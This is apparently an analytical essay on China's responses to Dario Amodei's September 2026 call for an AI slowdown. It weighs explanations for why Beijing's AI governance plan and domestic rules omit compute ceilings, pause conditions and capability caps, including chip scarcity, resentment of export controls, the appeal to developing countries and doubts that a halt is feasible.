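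The foreign ministry did answer a second appeal, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 12 September. Amodei asked the industry to slow down and said that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his claim that his measures, if executed well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

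Two days later the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. He added that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

Guo's quoted words neither accept nor refuse a slower pace. Many headlines reported a refusal, including that of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. But Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that Guo was asked about both the calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger the world. "Fear-mongering" describes that claim at least as well as it describes the calls for a slowdown.

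The state-run Global Times was blunter. Its 13 September editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the essay's true aim was to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* also quoted the editorial's warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The newspaper was using the danger as an argument for including China, so it could hardly dismiss that danger.

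Reports differ on what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that the ministry called the essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony. The Associated Press, in a story WYSO published as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), reported that the ministry was responding to an American advisory that accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Until the ministry's full remarks are available, it is safer not to count them as an answer on pacing.

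Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the same weekend. He accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold others back, and warned of AI in the hands of hostile forces. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he meant threats to political, institutional and ideological security and to critical information infrastructure. The Insider, a Russian outlet summarising a Washington Post report, presented the essay as linking the slowdown proposal to American export controls. But the passage it quoted doesn't mention a slowdown, and because Chen's essay was a magazine article, he had probably finished it before Amodei's appeared, one day earlier than his own.

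Taken together, Chinese state media rejected Amodei's proposal as a package, while the one clear official answer avoided the question of pace.

### Developing countries and domestic rules

One explanation is that the plan had to please developing countries, which want more AI and would see limits as a way of keeping them poor. Chinese officials often speak in these terms. China Daily reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers". In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages. Another commentary, China Daily's *Smarten up*, published ten days after the plan, observed that governments were putting AI innovation first and that fast-changing national policies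 made international consensus uncertain. A drafter who shared that view would naturally have left out anything contentious.

A limit on the most advanced models would have little effect on developing countries, which weakens this explanation. None of them trains models anywhere near the size that such a limit would affect, and they could go on using existing ones. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. The explanation also doesn't account for the lack of such limits in Chinese texts that no developing country had to approve, such as the domestic rules.

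A second explanation is that Beijing prefers to regulate AI at home and keeps its international texts general. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* said it was understandable for countries to fit AI rules to their own political systems and economic priorities, but wanted those rules to work together. Kristy Loke, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, described Chinese policy since 2023 as both pro-governance and pro-development. She wrote that the State Council told regulators to issue timely, narrow prohibitions without deterring good-faith innovators. She expected a similar balance for open-weight models, including prohibitions on "unchecked capabilities".

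That explanation is incomplete, because the limits missing from the plan don't appear in domestic rules either. The internet regulator's updated AI safety framework of September 2026 comes closest in subject. According to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Guardian report, it covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from powerful models and the still hypothetical case of a system that improves itself. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the framework stresses monitoring whether AI progress is moving beyond human expectations and control. A pause condition would require both such monitoring and a duty to stop, but neither account mentions a duty to stop.

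Beijing may not have decided what limits it wants, and may want to keep the choice to itself until it has. This weaker version of the explanation is harder to dismiss. The plan's wording is consistent with it, but almost any cautious wording would be.

### Would a ceiling freeze China's position?

Many analysts connect China's attitude to its shortage of computing power. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that "China is definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. In the Guardian interview that Enikos summarised, he added that China does not want to risk its progress in catching up and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

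There is good evidence for the shortage. People in the industry told Alvin Wang Graylin at WAIC 2026 that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders. Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 weaker chips into one system. Graylin also cited projections from the US Congress that China would make a chip comparable to Nvidia's H200 by 2028. A government that expected this would have a reason to postpone talks about computing power until then.

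Whether a limit would hurt China depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the largest American training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the largest Chinese one 2 × 10²⁵. A freeze at current levels would preserve the 25-fold gap. A common ceiling of 10²⁶ would narrow it, because the American developer could not repeat its last run, while the Chinese developer could still train with five times as many operations as before. A country that is behind in computing power should oppose the freeze and might even favour the ceiling.

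The ceiling would have drawbacks for China too. American developers would still have the models they had already trained and could improve them with methods that need less computing power. Chinese officials would also have to trust that American companies were obeying the ceiling. Still, a shortage of chips alone explains opposition to a freeze better than it explains the absence of any compute limit, and it hardly explains the absence of a capability cap. A rule against models that can guide someone through making a nerve agent, for example, would apply equally to countries regardless of how many chips they have.

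Some analysts also doubt that China is still far enough behind for this to matter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, despite tighter chip controls. On those figures, a freeze would lock in only a small disadvantage in capability, though a large one in hardware. The figures also fit Su's account, since a country about to catch up has more to lose from a pause than one that has given up.

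### Limits as another form of export control

Many Chinese commentators object mainly to who is proposing the limits. American controls on chips, which Washington justifies on national security grounds, were the first large restrictions on AI that China encountered. When Washington announced new controls in January 2025, China's foreign ministry accused it of overstretching the concept of national security and said AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*, a commentary on a speech by the adviser, explained the position as a conflict between national security and a right to development.

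Restrictions on models later drew the same criticism. After Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics.

Amodei's essay is the best evidence for this view because it combined the two ideas. The Global Times editorial accused him of wanting to "strangle" China's AI development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, as ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarised it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while seeking to hold it back, and the essay did do both. Amodei could reply that a larger lead would give democracies more room to slow down safely, but that reasoning gives Beijing no incentive to help.

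Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society was more neutral in the Associated Press story. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

The best reply is that Beijing does not object to such controls in principle. In October 2026 it proposed export licences for its own strongest models, and Graylin had noted in July that such a step would mean adopting the restrictive approach China condemns. The objection also does not apply to limits China sets for itself. Beijing could ban its companies from building certain dangerous systems without conceding anything to Washington.

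The containment argument has also become too flexible to test, because both American restraint and its opposite can count as containment. In Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), Chinese experts said that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to stop both aim to contain China.

### Do officials think a halt is needed, or possible?

Officials may also have left limits out because they saw no need for them. Graylin found that Chinese regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and content. He also found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence modestly, as a system "smart enough to do human work". The laboratories see it as one long-term goal among several, so a pause to prevent a sudden leap to something far more powerful may seem unnecessary to them. Mint reported that senior executives in China's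 AI sector have generally not advocated slowing down for safety.

Some Chinese experts go further and distrust the warnings themselves. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI-controlled robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. He said that a company that persuades a government its product will decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation rises. Researchers at Fudan University similarly found that the proposals in an earlier policy essay by Amodei overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. A commercial motive is a reason to check a warning but doesn't make it false, and Chinese companies have commercial motives for dismissing such warnings.

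Some evidence from 2026 suggests that Beijing is not indifferent to severe risks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, citing the new safety framework, told the Guardian that there was more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Paul Triolo, who attended WAIC in both 2025 and 2026, saw a major change over that year in how Chinese participants thought about safety. He said a leading AI safety researcher had quipped that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". If Triolo is right, indifference explains the July 2025 plan better than it explains Beijing's position a year later.

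Officials could also take the danger seriously and still consider an international halt unrealistic. President Trump's response to Amodei would have strengthened the distrust of American promises that Graylin encountered at WAIC. The day before Guo spoke, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the next day he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy". A Chinese diplomat who wanted a slowdown would have had nobody in the American government to negotiate with.

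### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The limits missing from the plan are also missing from China's domestic rules. Neither the wish to please developing countries nor the preference for domestic regulation can therefore be the main reason for their absence, though both may have shaped the plan's wording.

It is much harder to tell whether scarce computing power, resentment of export controls or doubts about a halt explains the plan's silence. Any of the three would lead Beijing to reject Amodei's September 2026 proposal, which would have slowed China more than the United States, came with chip controls and lacked the American president's support. The July letter might have been a better test because it came from employees rather than the head of a company, but China apparently did not respond to it.

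Graylin's contacts most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from American sanctions and export control lists. Beijing's response to an offer that included some of this relief would be more informative. If Washington combined the relief with a common ceiling on training runs and Beijing still refused, resentment of export controls would look like a pretext. If Beijing grew more willing to discuss compute limits as Huawei's chips improved, that would support the scarcity explanation.

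Capability caps are the only limit whose absence the evidence begins to explain. China could ban models that help people make biological weapons domestically without using up chips or having to trust Washington. It had not done so, which suggests that officials either gave the danger a low priority or did not think it could be measured well enough to regulate. The same inference applies to the United States, whose own plan named the danger but set no cap.
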